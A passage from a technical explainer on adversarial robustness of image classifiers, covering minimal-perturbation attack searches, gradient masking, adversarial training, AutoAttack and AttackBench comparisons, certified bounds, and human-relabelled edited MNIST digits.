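They chose c using 20 rounds of binary search, with 10,000 gradient steps each. They also recommended starting from several random points near the image. They rounded the final pixel values to the 256 levels an image file can hold. Earlier work had mostly ignored rounding, which can undo a very small change.

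This procedure suits ℓ2, but the other norms needed adjustments. The ℓ0 norm counts altered pixels and has no useful gradient. The ℓ0 version therefore runs the ℓ2 search, finds the altered pixel that contributes least to the new label, and fixes it at its original value. It repeats this until the ℓ2 search fails on the remaining pixels. In ℓ∞, only the largest change counts, so the search tends to reduce one pixel's change while increasing another's, then reverse both. The ℓ∞ version penalises every change above a threshold and lowers the threshold by 10% after each success.

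Each figure below is the average size of the change when the attacker may choose whichever wrong label is easiest to reach, as the definition of the minimal perturbation allows.

| Norm | Data | Carlini and Wagner | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | MNIST | 8.5 | 17 |
| ℓ0 | CIFAR-10 | 5.9 | 20 |
| ℓ2 | MNIST | 1.36 | 2.11 |
| ℓ2 | CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| ℓ∞ | MNIST | 0.13 | 0.14 |
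| ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10 | 0.0092 | 0.0078 |

The earlier ℓ2 figures come from DeepFool. In the last row, a version of the sign method that takes many small steps did better than Carlini and Wagner's new search. Both methods succeeded on every image, so the new search had not found the smallest change for at least some of these images.

### Why a search gives only an upper bound

The size of the change a search finds is only an upper bound on the robustness radius, and gradient-based searches can easily miss a smaller change.

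Suppose the input is a single number x, and the label depends on whether the score (x + 1)(3 − x)e⁻ˣ is positive or negative. The score is zero at x = −1 and x = 3. At x = 0 the score is 3 and its slope is −1, so DeepFool's linear approximation predicts a boundary at x = 3. That boundary exists, so DeepFool stops there and gives a radius of about 3. The true radius is 1, because the boundary at −1 is closer. A search from 0 that only ever lowers the score won't find that boundary, because the score rises slightly to the left of 0 before it falls.

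Measuring this error requires knowing the true minimum. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues computed it for an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units. They used Reluplex, a program that either finds a change of a given size that produces a chosen label or proves that none exists. They repeated this for different sizes until they knew the minimum to within 0.001. They tried 10 images with nine wrong labels each and measured changes in ℓ∞. Reluplex finished 38 of these 90 cases, and the true minimum in those cases was on average about 12% smaller than the change Carlini and Wagner's search found.

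That is a fairly good result for the search, but in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller. This happened because, as in the example above, the first steps led away from the nearest boundary. Random starting points didn't help much. The results come from a tiny network, and the cases Reluplex could finish may not be typical.

### How a failed search can look like robustness

A defence that makes the search worse without moving the boundary increases the measured radius but not the true one. Defensive distillation is the best-known early example. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained a network while dividing its logits by a constant T, called the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. They then trained a second network of the same shape to reproduce the first one's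 probabilities, again at temperature T. When classifying new images, they set T back to 1. The success rate of an existing attack fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. They also found that distillation could reduce the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰, which they took as a sign that the network had become less sensitive.

Carlini and Wagner traced the tiny gradients to the size of the network's logits. A network trained at T = 100 learns to produce logits about 100 times as large, to make up for dividing them by T. Without the division, these logits give one label a probability of almost exactly 1 and the others almost exactly 0. The gradients are then so small that they round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. L-BFGS and DeepFool need those gradients to find a direction, so they stop however close the boundary is.

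Carlini and Wagner's margin loss uses the logits directly, and their search succeeded on every image in all three norms. The average ℓ2 change for the easiest wrong label rose from 1.36 to 1.7 on MNIST and from 0.17 to 0.36 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 radius may therefore have doubled, but it was still small and far below what the original success rates suggested. With an older attack on MNIST, Papernot and colleagues had seen the success rate drop from 91% at temperature T = 1 to 0.5% at T = 100. With the new search, temperature had almost no correlation with the size of the change (−0.05).

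They also got past the defence without running a search on the distilled network. They altered images so that an ordinary network misclassified them with high confidence, then gave the same images to the distilled network. When the ordinary network's confidence was high enough, the distilled network misclassified practically all of them too.

Similar mistakes continued for years. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. Seven owed their apparent robustness to gradients that were missing, random or numerically unusable. The researchers worked around these obstacles, for example by averaging the gradient over many random draws, and defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly. They also listed signs that a search is failing, such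 as an attack that sometimes fails even with no limit on its changes, or random guessing that finds errors a gradient search misses.

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) showed that even CLEVER, a method meant to estimate a lower bound on the smallest change, can overestimate it. In 2024, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* still listed unhelpful gradients among the most common reasons why defences look effective and later fail.

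A weak search can also mislead people about how training affects robustness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network further on images altered by the sign method, and measured its robustness after each pass through the data. Robustness measured with DeepFool fell after the first pass. Measurements with the sign method did not reveal this drop and overstated the later improvement.

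### The move to fixed budgets

Researchers wanted to enlarge the radius as well as measure it, and the obvious way was to train networks on altered images with their original labels. This requires new altered images throughout training, because the boundary moves as the network learns. L-BFGS took many seconds per image, which made this impractical. The sign method needs only one extra gradient, and Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut an MNIST network's error rate on sign-method images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same size made almost no difference.

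Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this approach into a precise objective. For network weights θ and images x with labels y, they wanted to

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part looks for the most damaging change within the budget, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that damage. They used projected gradient descent for the inner part. It starts from a random point within the budget, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, returns any pixel that has changed by more than ε to that limit, and repeats. They used 7 steps when training on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner had used up to 200,000 steps per image in their comparison of loss functions.

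A fixed budget also has a mathematical advantage, because the set of permitted changes stays the same as the weights change. With minimal perturbations, only changes that cross the decision boundary are permitted, so the set depends on the weights. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) identifies this dependence as a technical obstacle to enlarging the radius directly.

A search with a fixed budget may not find the worst change, but Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that theirs came close. They started the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the runs ended in different places with very similar losses. From this they conjectured that other gradient-based methods wouldn't do much better.

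On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, their network classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%. Athalye and colleagues later found no sign of unhelpful gradients in this defence and measured a similar 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Carlini, Katz and colleagues applied the same kind of training to their small MNIST network. In the 35 cases that Reluplex could finish both with and without this training, the average true minimum rose from 0.039 to 0.165. Reluplex proved these minimums, so no future attack can undo the increase. But in 7 of the 35 cases the minimum fell, by an average of 12.8%.

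Adversarial training left the CIFAR-10 network less accurate on unaltered images than the 95.2% it would have reached with ordinary training. Small networks could fail to learn anything useful under this training and give every image the same label. Training against a budget also protects mainly within that budget. On MNIST, robust accuracy dropped sharply just above 0.3.

The choice of norm also mattered. In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L₁-based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) fooled the MNIST network with changes that exceeded 0.3 at some pixels but caused little visible distortion overall. Mądry and colleagues had found good accuracy under ℓ2 changes large enough to confuse people, but they had tested this only with projected gradient descent, and the search could have missed changes that would fool the network. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network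 model on MNIST* (2018) considered their defence and still concluded that the problem was far from solved, even for MNIST's simple digits.

A single budget also sets the same limit for every image, although some images are much closer than others to one with a different true label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already found that training on DeepFool's changes made networks less robust when the changes were doubled or tripled. They suggested that some of the altered digits really had changed class, such as a 1 that had become a 7. Mądry and colleagues cite an extreme case, an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. With any budget above 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could truly achieve this.

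Ding and colleagues tried to combine the strengths of both approaches by giving each training image its own budget. Their method runs projected gradient descent, then moves back or forward along the direction it found until it reaches the boundary. It trains the network on the image at that point, which pushes the boundary outwards, and stops enlarging an image's budget at a preset maximum. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the resulting networks matched the best ones trained with carefully chosen fixed budgets. The method still relies on an approximate search for the smallest change, and the preset maximum, like ε, is the same for every image.

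## Measuring an image classifier's smallest changes today

Fixed budgets became standard for testing classifiers as well as for training them. *RobustBench*, which *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as the most widely used benchmark of its kind, ranks models by robust accuracy at a single budget for each dataset and norm. The budgets are the customary 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet.

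The benchmark measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that choose their own step sizes. They start with large steps, and when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, they halve the step size and return to the best point so far. One of the two uses a loss that divides the margin between the top two logits by the gap between the first and the third. For logits of 5, 2 and 1, this ratio is 3/4, even if the network multiplies all its logits by 100. Scaling up the logits, which made defensive distillation look effective, therefore doesn't work against this attack. The third attack searches for a minimal perturbation, and the fourth uses no gradients. Each attack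 runs only on the images for which the earlier attacks failed.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10 percentage points. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

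AutoAttack tests only whether an image withstands a given budget, so plotting robust accuracy against budget means running it again for each one. A search for minimal perturbations gives the whole curve in one run, and such searches have become much faster since Carlini and Wagner's.

### Searches that adjust the radius as they go

Carlini and Wagner's search is slow mainly because of the constant c, which balances progress towards a wrong label against the size of the change. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) found that the best c ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ across MNIST images, so the search has to try many values for each image.

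Their own method, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), has no such constant. It keeps a current radius ε. At each step it moves the image a fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss, then rescales the total change so that its ℓ2 length is ε. It then multiplies ε by 1 − γ if the network misclassifies the result, and by 1 + γ if it doesn't, where γ is a small number.

Suppose γ is 0.05 and the boundary lies at distance 0.9 in the direction of the search. Starting from a radius of 1, the search succeeds at 1, 0.95 and 0.9025, fails at 0.857, and succeeds again at 0.9002. A success followed by a failure multiplies the radius by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the search can approach the boundary in steps much smaller than 5%. In a real search the direction also changes, and the image moves along the boundary towards a nearer point. Attacking 1,000 ImageNet images took less than 10 minutes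 with DDN and more than 35 hours with Carlini and Wagner's method, and DDN's results were better.

DDN works only for ℓ2. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) extended the idea to all four norms in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*. Their method, FMN, uses ε as an upper limit on the size of the change, because forcing an exact size hampers the search in norms such as ℓ0. Until it finds a change that alters the classifier's decision, FMN sets ε with the same kind of linear estimate as DeepFool. After that, it shrinks ε after each success and increases it after each failure, by steadily smaller percentages. When it shrinks ε, it also keeps it no larger than the smallest successful change found so far.

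Since the ℓ0 count has no useful gradient, FMN simply keeps the largest changes and discards the rest. In *σ-zero*, Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) replaced the count with a smooth function, in which a value that has changed by d contributes

d² / (d² + σ)

With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 contributes 0.996, a change of 0.01 contributes 0.09, and no change contributes 0. The sum is close to a count of the changes, but it has a gradient. Minimizing the sum alone tends to leave tiny changes all over the image, so σ-zero also resets every change below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold while the network misclassifies the image and lowers it otherwise.

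Against the hardest CIFAR-10 model in the σ-zero experiments, σ-zero needed to change 32 of the median image's 3,072 colour values, while FMN needed to change 52. An older method that starts from an already misclassified image needed 34 changes. On a robust ImageNet model, the two methods needed 14 and 13 changes, but the older one took 205 seconds per image and σ-zero took less than 3.

### Scoring a search against a pool of others

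Papers on new attacks nearly always report that the new attack beats older ones, but the papers use different models, software and amounts of computation. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) built *AttackBench* to compare attacks on equal terms. It gives every attack 2,000 queries per image, where a query is one pass through the network, either forwards to compute the logits or backwards to compute the gradient.

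Nobody knows the true radii of large networks, so AttackBench compares each attack with the best result from the whole pool. For each image, it takes the smallest change that any attack in the pool has found. Later work calls the resulting curve of robust accuracy the attack frontier. Suppose a model classifies three images correctly and two attacks find changes of these sizes:

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Frontier |
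|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The frontier reaches zero robust accuracy at ε = 4. Up to that point, the area under each curve is the average distance, with anything above 4 counted as 4. That gives 8/3 for each attack and 7/3 for the frontier. An attack that never succeeded would leave robust accuracy at 100%, for an area of 4. The optimality index is the reduction in area that an attack achieves, as a share of the frontier's reduction:

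(4 − 8/3) / (4 − 7/3) = 0.8

If a model's ordinary accuracy is below 100%, the starting area is that accuracy multiplied by the frontier's end point. Each attack here scores 80%, and taking the better of their two results for each image gives a score of 100%.

If a third attack finds a change of size 1 for the second image, the frontier's area falls to 2. The combined test's score drops from 100% to 83%, although it still finds the same changes. A score of 100% therefore means only that no other attack in the pool has found smaller changes.

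Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine models. No attack averaged 100%. On CIFAR-10, the best scores were 98.4% in ℓ0 (σ-zero), 93.2% in ℓ1, 92.9% in ℓ2 (DDN) and 97.6% in ℓ∞ (a version of AutoAttack's projected gradient descent).

The same attack could score very differently depending on the software. On CIFAR-10 in ℓ1, one attack scored 90.9% with its authors' code and 26% in a popular library. The library's version used five random starts instead of one, which used up the queries before it could try smaller perturbation budgets. On ImageNet in ℓ2, the authors' code for the same attack scored only 36.2%, against 95.9% for another library's version, which used a different loss function. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that a weak implementation can make a vulnerable model look safe, and they note that regulators are starting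 to set robustness requirements.

### A pooled search compared with AutoAttack

If different attacks do best on different images, a tester should combine them, but running the whole pool takes a lot of computation. In a July 2026 study, Scionis and colleagues looked for the combination that gets closest to the frontier with a given number of queries. Their pool had seven methods, including DDN, FMN, σ-zero and a new version of AutoAttack's gradient search that adapts its radius. Most could also run from five random starts, and all could target each of the nine most likely wrong labels.

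A simple algorithm builds the combination. It repeatedly gives more queries to the attack that would raise the average optimality index most per extra query, until the total reaches 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. Some attacks end up with only 100 or 200 queries, because running them longer rarely finds a smaller change that alters the classifier's decision.

The researchers used 30 robust models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each model and norm. They chose the combinations using 17 of the models and tested them on the other 13. AutoAttack doesn't report distances, so they ran it at ten budgets per model and drew straight lines between the results.

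The table gives the results on the 13 held-out models with 12,000 queries. The last column shows how much lower the combination's robust accuracy was than AutoAttack's at the usual budget, so a positive number means the combination found more errors.

| Norm | Average optimality, combination | Average optimality, AutoAttack | Models where the combination was at least as good over the whole curve | The same, at the usual budget | Average difference at the usual budget |
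|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 99.3% | no version tested | – | – | – |
| ℓ1 | 98.9% | 97.8% | 13 | 10 | 0.6 points |
| ℓ2 | 99.6% | 97.1% | 12 | 13 | 1.5 points |
| ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 99.2% | 10 | 5 | −0.2 points |

The most important result is in ℓ2, where AutoAttack measured 20.3% robust accuracy for one ImageNet model and the combination measured 15.5%. Almost a quarter of the apparent robustness was therefore due to errors AutoAttack missed. In ℓ∞, the norm researchers have studied most, AutoAttack is still slightly better at its usual budget. The small differences over whole curves deserve some caution, because a straight line between two measured points can lie above the real curve and make AutoAttack look weaker than it is. The comparison at the usual budget doesn't have this problem.

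The combination also uses a predictable number of queries, whereas AutoAttack's query count varies because it stops attacking an image once it finds an error. AutoAttack's average ranged from 192 queries per image on the weakest held-out models to 7,006 on the strongest.

### How far the rankings move

Scionis and colleagues also used AutoAttack to rank the models at ten budgets. In ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking across those budgets. In ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places.

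Some change in model rankings between budgets is unavoidable, because a ranking at a tiny budget is almost a ranking by ordinary accuracy. In ℓ∞, the researchers found only one pair of models whose order reversed above the usual budget, so most of the changes in that norm presumably happen below it. Still, a model's place on a leaderboard is a poor predictor of its place at other budgets, especially in ℓ2.

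To avoid choosing a budget, they score each model by the area under its whole curve, as a percentage of the area for an imaginary model that has the largest radius found for each image. The four CIFAR-10 models that come first in one norm or another show how much the choice of norm still matters:

| Norm used in training | Rank in ℓ0 | Rank in ℓ1 | Rank in ℓ2 | Rank in ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
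| ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |

Each of these models ranks first in the norm it was trained on. The model that ranks first in ℓ∞ is in the bottom half in the other three norms, although people most often compare models in ℓ∞. The pattern is weaker on ImageNet, where three models from the same research group do well in all four norms.

The main limitation, which Scionis and colleagues acknowledge, is that the attack frontier depends on the pool of attacks and a model's score depends on the other models. They published their pool so that others can use the same one. Building a frontier also requires running every attack in full on the reference models, and the query budget leaves out this computation. All the attacks in the pool rely on gradients, so the method can overrate a defence that hides or distorts them. AutoAttack has some protection against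 this because one of its attacks uses no gradients. *RobustBench* avoids part of the problem by excluding classifiers that have generally zero gradients, make random choices, or run an optimisation for each input.

To save queries when testing a new defence, the researchers suggest rejecting it if its curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established model's curve after 12,000, because further queries can only lower the new defence's curve. This is sensible in practice, but it doesn't prove that the established model is more robust, since a better attack might lower that model's curve even further. A proof would require a lower bound on the established model's radii.

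### Exact answers and what they cost

Most programs that compute exact radii are for networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on a positive input unchanged (on) and turn a negative one into zero (off). If we know which ReLUs are on, the network is linear, and computers can quickly find the smallest ℓ1 or ℓ∞ change by linear programming. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, which is about a million for 20 ReLUs and about 10³⁰ for 100.

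In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) represent each ReLU's state by a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If a ReLU's input x lies between −1 and 2, its output y has to satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ 2a, y ≤ x + (1 − a)

When a is 1, the second and fourth conditions force y to equal x. When a is 0, the first and third force y to be 0. A standard solver can search the combinations, ruling out many at a time, until it finds a change that alters the decision or proves that none exists. Repeating the search with different budgets narrows down the radius.

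The method is practical because most ReLUs stay always on or always off under small changes to an image, and these need no variable. For one MNIST network trained to have provable robustness, checking a budget of 0.1 in ℓ∞ took 3.5 seconds per image on average. It took 58 seconds when the program calculated the ReLUs' ranges over all possible images instead of only those within the budget.

Tjeng and colleagues were the first to find the exact robust accuracy of an MNIST classifier at that budget. They found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none existed for the rest. They also checked networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, although a time limit can leave some images undecided.

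This was a great improvement on earlier programs. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) reports that Reluplex could take several hours on one input to a network with 300 hidden units. On the tiny MNIST network that Carlini and colleagues studied, Reluplex finished only 6 of 90 cases in ℓ1. But the problem is NP-hard, so no method is likely to be fast on every network. *FormuEvo* (August 2026) uses a language model to look for versions of such problems that solvers can handle faster, and its test cases still included finding the smallest ℓ1 change to an input of a simple ReLU network.

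### Certificates that don't need the exact radius

A certificate only has to give a size below the true radius, which can be much easier to compute than the radius itself. One approach is to build the network so that its logits can't change quickly as the input changes. If the top logit leads the next by 3, and the lead can shrink by at most 2 per unit of distance, no change smaller than 1.5 can alter the decision. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that this check adds no computing time when the network is in use.

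Randomized smoothing works for networks of any design. It turns the network into a new classifier, which adds random noise to many copies of the image and returns the label that the network gives most often. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ for each colour value. If the network gives the winning label to a noisy copy with probability p, no ℓ2 change smaller than

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the new classifier's decision. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed quantity stays below with probability p. For p = 0.99 it is 2.326, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16.

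Changing the image shifts all its noisy copies together. For a given p, the fewest copies keep the winning label when the boundary between that label and another is flat and at right angles to the shift. If 99% of the copies start on the winning side, the boundary is 2.326 standard deviations from the image, a distance of 1.16. A shift of 1 towards the boundary leaves 63% of the copies on the winning side, and a shift of 1.16 leaves half.

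In practice p has to be estimated, which limits the certificate. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, one can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23. With 100,000 copies the limit rises to about 1.9. No image can get a larger certificate at the same noise level, number of copies and confidence, however far away the boundary is. The certificate applies to the new classifier, not the original network, and has a small chance of being wrong.

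More noise allows certificates with larger radii but hides more of the image. In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026), the share of images that a classifier provably got right within an ℓ2 radius of 2 rose from 8.5% to 12.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 5.4% to 24.8% on ImageNet when the noise level σ increased from 0.25 to 0.5.

### The gap between the two bounds

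Suppose a certificate proves that no ℓ2 change smaller than 1.16 alters a classifier's decision on an image, and an attack alters that decision with a change of 2.9. The radius is then between 1.16 and 2.9. The classifier withstands a budget of 1 and fails at 3, but its behaviour at 2 is unknown. Over a collection of images, the true robust accuracy at a given budget lies between the share certified at that budget and the share that the attack failed to break.

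These gaps are still wide. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) compares the two bounds for a network that estimates how far a handwritten digit has been rotated. For most images, the attack's radius was two to five times the certified one, and the ratio averaged 3.4 over 82 images. That average leaves out 18 others for which the attack found nothing at any size it tried, so the average for all 100 could well be higher. The network returns a number instead of a label, but the paper compares the gap with those for classifiers, where it says the true radius is often at least twice the certified one.

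In the 2026 study of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, accuracy under attack was also well above certified accuracy at small budgets. But the certificates were measured in ℓ2 and the attacks in ℓ∞, so the gap partly reflects the difference between the norms. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by t gives an ℓ2 length of about 55t. An ℓ2 certificate of 1.16 therefore guarantees safety in ℓ∞ only up to about 0.021, or 5.4/255, which is less than the usual budget of 8/255.

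A gap between an attack's result and a certificate doesn't show whether the attack is weak or the certificate is loose. On Carlini and colleagues' tiny MNIST network, the attack's results were on average fairly close to the exact ℓ∞ minimums, which suggests that loose certificates account for most of the larger gaps. *RobustBench* reports only attack results, on the grounds that certificates often underestimate robustness considerably, especially for networks not trained for certification. But exact results exist mainly for small or specially trained networks, and attacks may do worse on large ones. Closing the gap would locate the decision boundary more precisely without showing whether it is in the right place, because a classifier can have a valid certificate for changes that, to a person, turn one digit into another.

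## Boolean rules and handwritten digits whose true label changes under small edits

Checking whether a decision boundary is in the right place requires the true labels of altered inputs, and for images, people have to supply those labels. The problem is easier to study in tasks where a simple rule gives the true label of every possible input. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) used such tasks to compare three definitions of a successful attack. These definitions often give the same result for photographs but can differ widely elsewhere.

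### Three definitions of a failure

Let f(x) be the model's answer for an input x, O(x) the true label, and x′ the altered input.

| Definition | The attack succeeds if | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | the model's answer changes |
| Corrupted instance | f(x′) ≠ O(x) | the answer differs from the original input's true label |
| Error region | f(x′) ≠ O(x′) | the answer is wrong for the altered input |

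The robustness radius uses the prediction-change definition. Robust accuracy uses the corrupted-instance definition, because the tester scores the changed input against the original label. All three definitions agree if the model classifies the original input correctly and the change preserves the true label.

Suppose each input is a string of ten bits, the true label is "yes" exactly when the first three bits are all 1, and the model has learned this rule perfectly. The model labels 1110000000 "yes". Flipping the first bit gives 0110000000, which the model correctly labels "no". This label differs from both the model's earlier answer and the original true label, so the attack succeeds under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. Under the error-region definition, no attack on this model can succeed, so its robustness is infinite.

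If all 1,024 inputs are equally likely, one flip can change the correct answer for half of them. The perfect model's robust accuracy is therefore 50% for one flip, 12.5% for two and 0% for three. A useless model that always answers "no" scores 87.5% for any number of flips, because "no" is the correct answer for 87.5% of the inputs.

The usual definitions can also make a model look more robust than it is. Diochnos and colleagues tested a standard learning algorithm on strings of 100 bits, where the true label is "yes" if certain bits are all 1. The algorithm starts by requiring all 100 bits to be 1, and drops a requirement whenever a "yes" example violates it. If the true rule involves 20 bits, only about one random input in a million is a "yes". The 7,232 training examples almost never include one, so the algorithm keeps all 100 requirements.

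The resulting model is wrong on about one input in a million. Changing its answer takes about 50 flips on average, because about half of the 100 bits are 0 and all of them must become 1. But about 10 flips are enough to satisfy the true rule, and the model's unchanged answer of "no" is then wrong. Its robustness is about 50 by prediction change and about 10 by the error-region definition. The difference comes from invariance failures, which prediction change can't detect.

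### How close the errors are

A model with no errors has infinite error-region robustness, but even a few errors can put most inputs at risk. Diochnos and colleagues proved this for any classification task in which all strings of n bits are equally likely. If a model is wrong on 1% of them and n is large, an attacker who may flip about 1.17√n bits of each input can raise the error to 50%. With 2.34√n flips, the error reaches 99%. For 10,000 bits, these are 117 and 234 flips. (Constants of 1.52 and 3.04 are enough for every n.)

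The proof depends on how quickly a set of strings grows when one adds every string within a given number of flips. By a known theorem, the slowest-growing sets are essentially balls, such as all strings with fewer than a certain number of 1s. A random string of 10,000 bits has 5,000 1s on average, with a standard deviation of 50, so the 1% with the fewest 1s have at most about 4,884. Suppose the model is wrong on exactly these strings. Half of all strings have 5,000 1s or fewer, so at most about 116 flips can turn any of them into a string the model gets wrong. For any other error set of the same size, at least as many strings would be within that distance of an error.

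This is a strong result, but real data rarely consist of equally likely bits, and Diochnos and colleagues say the result doesn't cover images. The proof also shows only that the errors exist, not that an attacker could find them quickly.

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, used a similar argument to show that true labels can't be very stable either. Their theorem covers any way of sorting all possible images of n by n pixels into classes, including the way a person would sort them. If a class contains at most half of all possible images, changing a number of pixels proportional to n, out of n² in total, is enough to move most of its images into another class. For grey images of MNIST's size, their formula implies that fewer than half of the images in such a class keep their label no matter how 25 of their 784 pixels are changed.

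We can conclude little from this about ordinary digits. Nearly all possible images look like static, and most of those that a person could still read as a 3 are presumably very noisy. The altered image may also stop looking like a digit rather than become a different one.

### Why a better distance is hard to find

Tramèr and colleagues formally define sensitivity and invariance failures. Both definitions start from a correctly classified input x and an altered input x* at a distance of at most ε. A sensitivity adversarial example only needs a changed prediction, f(x*) ≠ f(x), and the true label is assumed to stay the same. In an invariance adversarial example, the prediction stays the same, f(x*) = f(x), but the true label changes, O(x*) ≠ O(x), and x* must still have a meaningful label. Without the distance limit, any digit that the model mistakes for an 8 would count as an invariance adversarial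 example for a correctly classified 8.

A model with almost perfect accuracy can be vulnerable to both sensitivity and invariance attacks. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3. The model has to decide which sphere a point is on. It measures the point's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates, and it still classifies nearly 100% of test points correctly. In a sensitivity attack, the attacker moves a point along the outer sphere until much of its length is in the ignored coordinates, and the model then places it on the inner sphere. In an invariance attack, the attacker increases the ignored coordinates of a point on the inner sphere until it reaches the outer one, and the model's answer stays the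 same. Sensitivity attacks work only on the outer sphere and invariance attacks only on the inner one, so a test that used just one kind would miss the model's failures on the other sphere.

A well-chosen budget cannot always prevent both failures. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives x a different meaningful label. A model that withstands every change within a budget larger than ε*(x) must have an invariance failure, as in the earlier two-value example. With a smaller budget, the model may still be fooled by larger changes that preserve the true label. In the ten-bit task, ε* is 1 for the input 1110000000, but flipping all of the last seven bits leaves the label unchanged. Any limit on the number of flips that allows every harmless change to this input therefore also allows some that change its label.

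Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the true labels if every input is closer to all inputs with its own label than to any input with a different one, and misaligned otherwise. The number of flipped bits is a misaligned distance in the ten-bit task, and the usual norms are misaligned for photographs. In one of their examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of 19, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible.

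Building an aligned distance is provably as hard as building a perfect classifier. Given an aligned distance, one can label every new input correctly by taking one labelled example from each class and copying the label of the nearest one. This works because an input is closer to everything in its own class than to anything outside it. Conversely, a perfect classifier provides an aligned distance, which is 0 between two inputs with the same label and 1 between two inputs with different labels.

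This rules out a perfect distance, but alignment is much stricter than the label-preservation assumption. Alignment requires any two pictures of cats to be closer to each other than either is to any picture of a dog. The label-preservation assumption requires only that nothing within the budget has a different label, and a misaligned norm can meet that requirement if the budget is small enough. Experiments are needed to determine whether the budgets in use are small enough.

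### Editing digits until people change their answer

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST, the only image collection for which researchers had built models that withstand large changes. Because human labels are expensive, they made one set of edited digits without reference to any model and tested every model on it.

To find small ℓ0 edits, they started with a digit, such as an 8, and collected the training images with other labels. They rotated these images by up to 20 degrees, shifted them by up to 6 pixels, slanted them and resized them, then picked the version closest to the 8, say a 3. They marked the pixels where the two images differed by more than half the brightness range and grouped these pixels into patches. They tried copying different combinations of patches onto the 8 and used an image-generating model to pick the result that looked most like a 3. Choosing among the patches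 halved the number of changed pixels on average. The successful edits changed an average of 25.9 of the 784 pixels.

For ℓ∞, the researchers moved every pixel by at most 0.3 or 0.4 towards its value in a suitable image of another digit. One of them also edited 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An edit counted as successful if at least 70% of the judges agreed on a new label. All the judges agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two, so the digits were easy to read before the edits.

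| Limit on the edit | Label changed, automated edits | Label changed, edits by hand |
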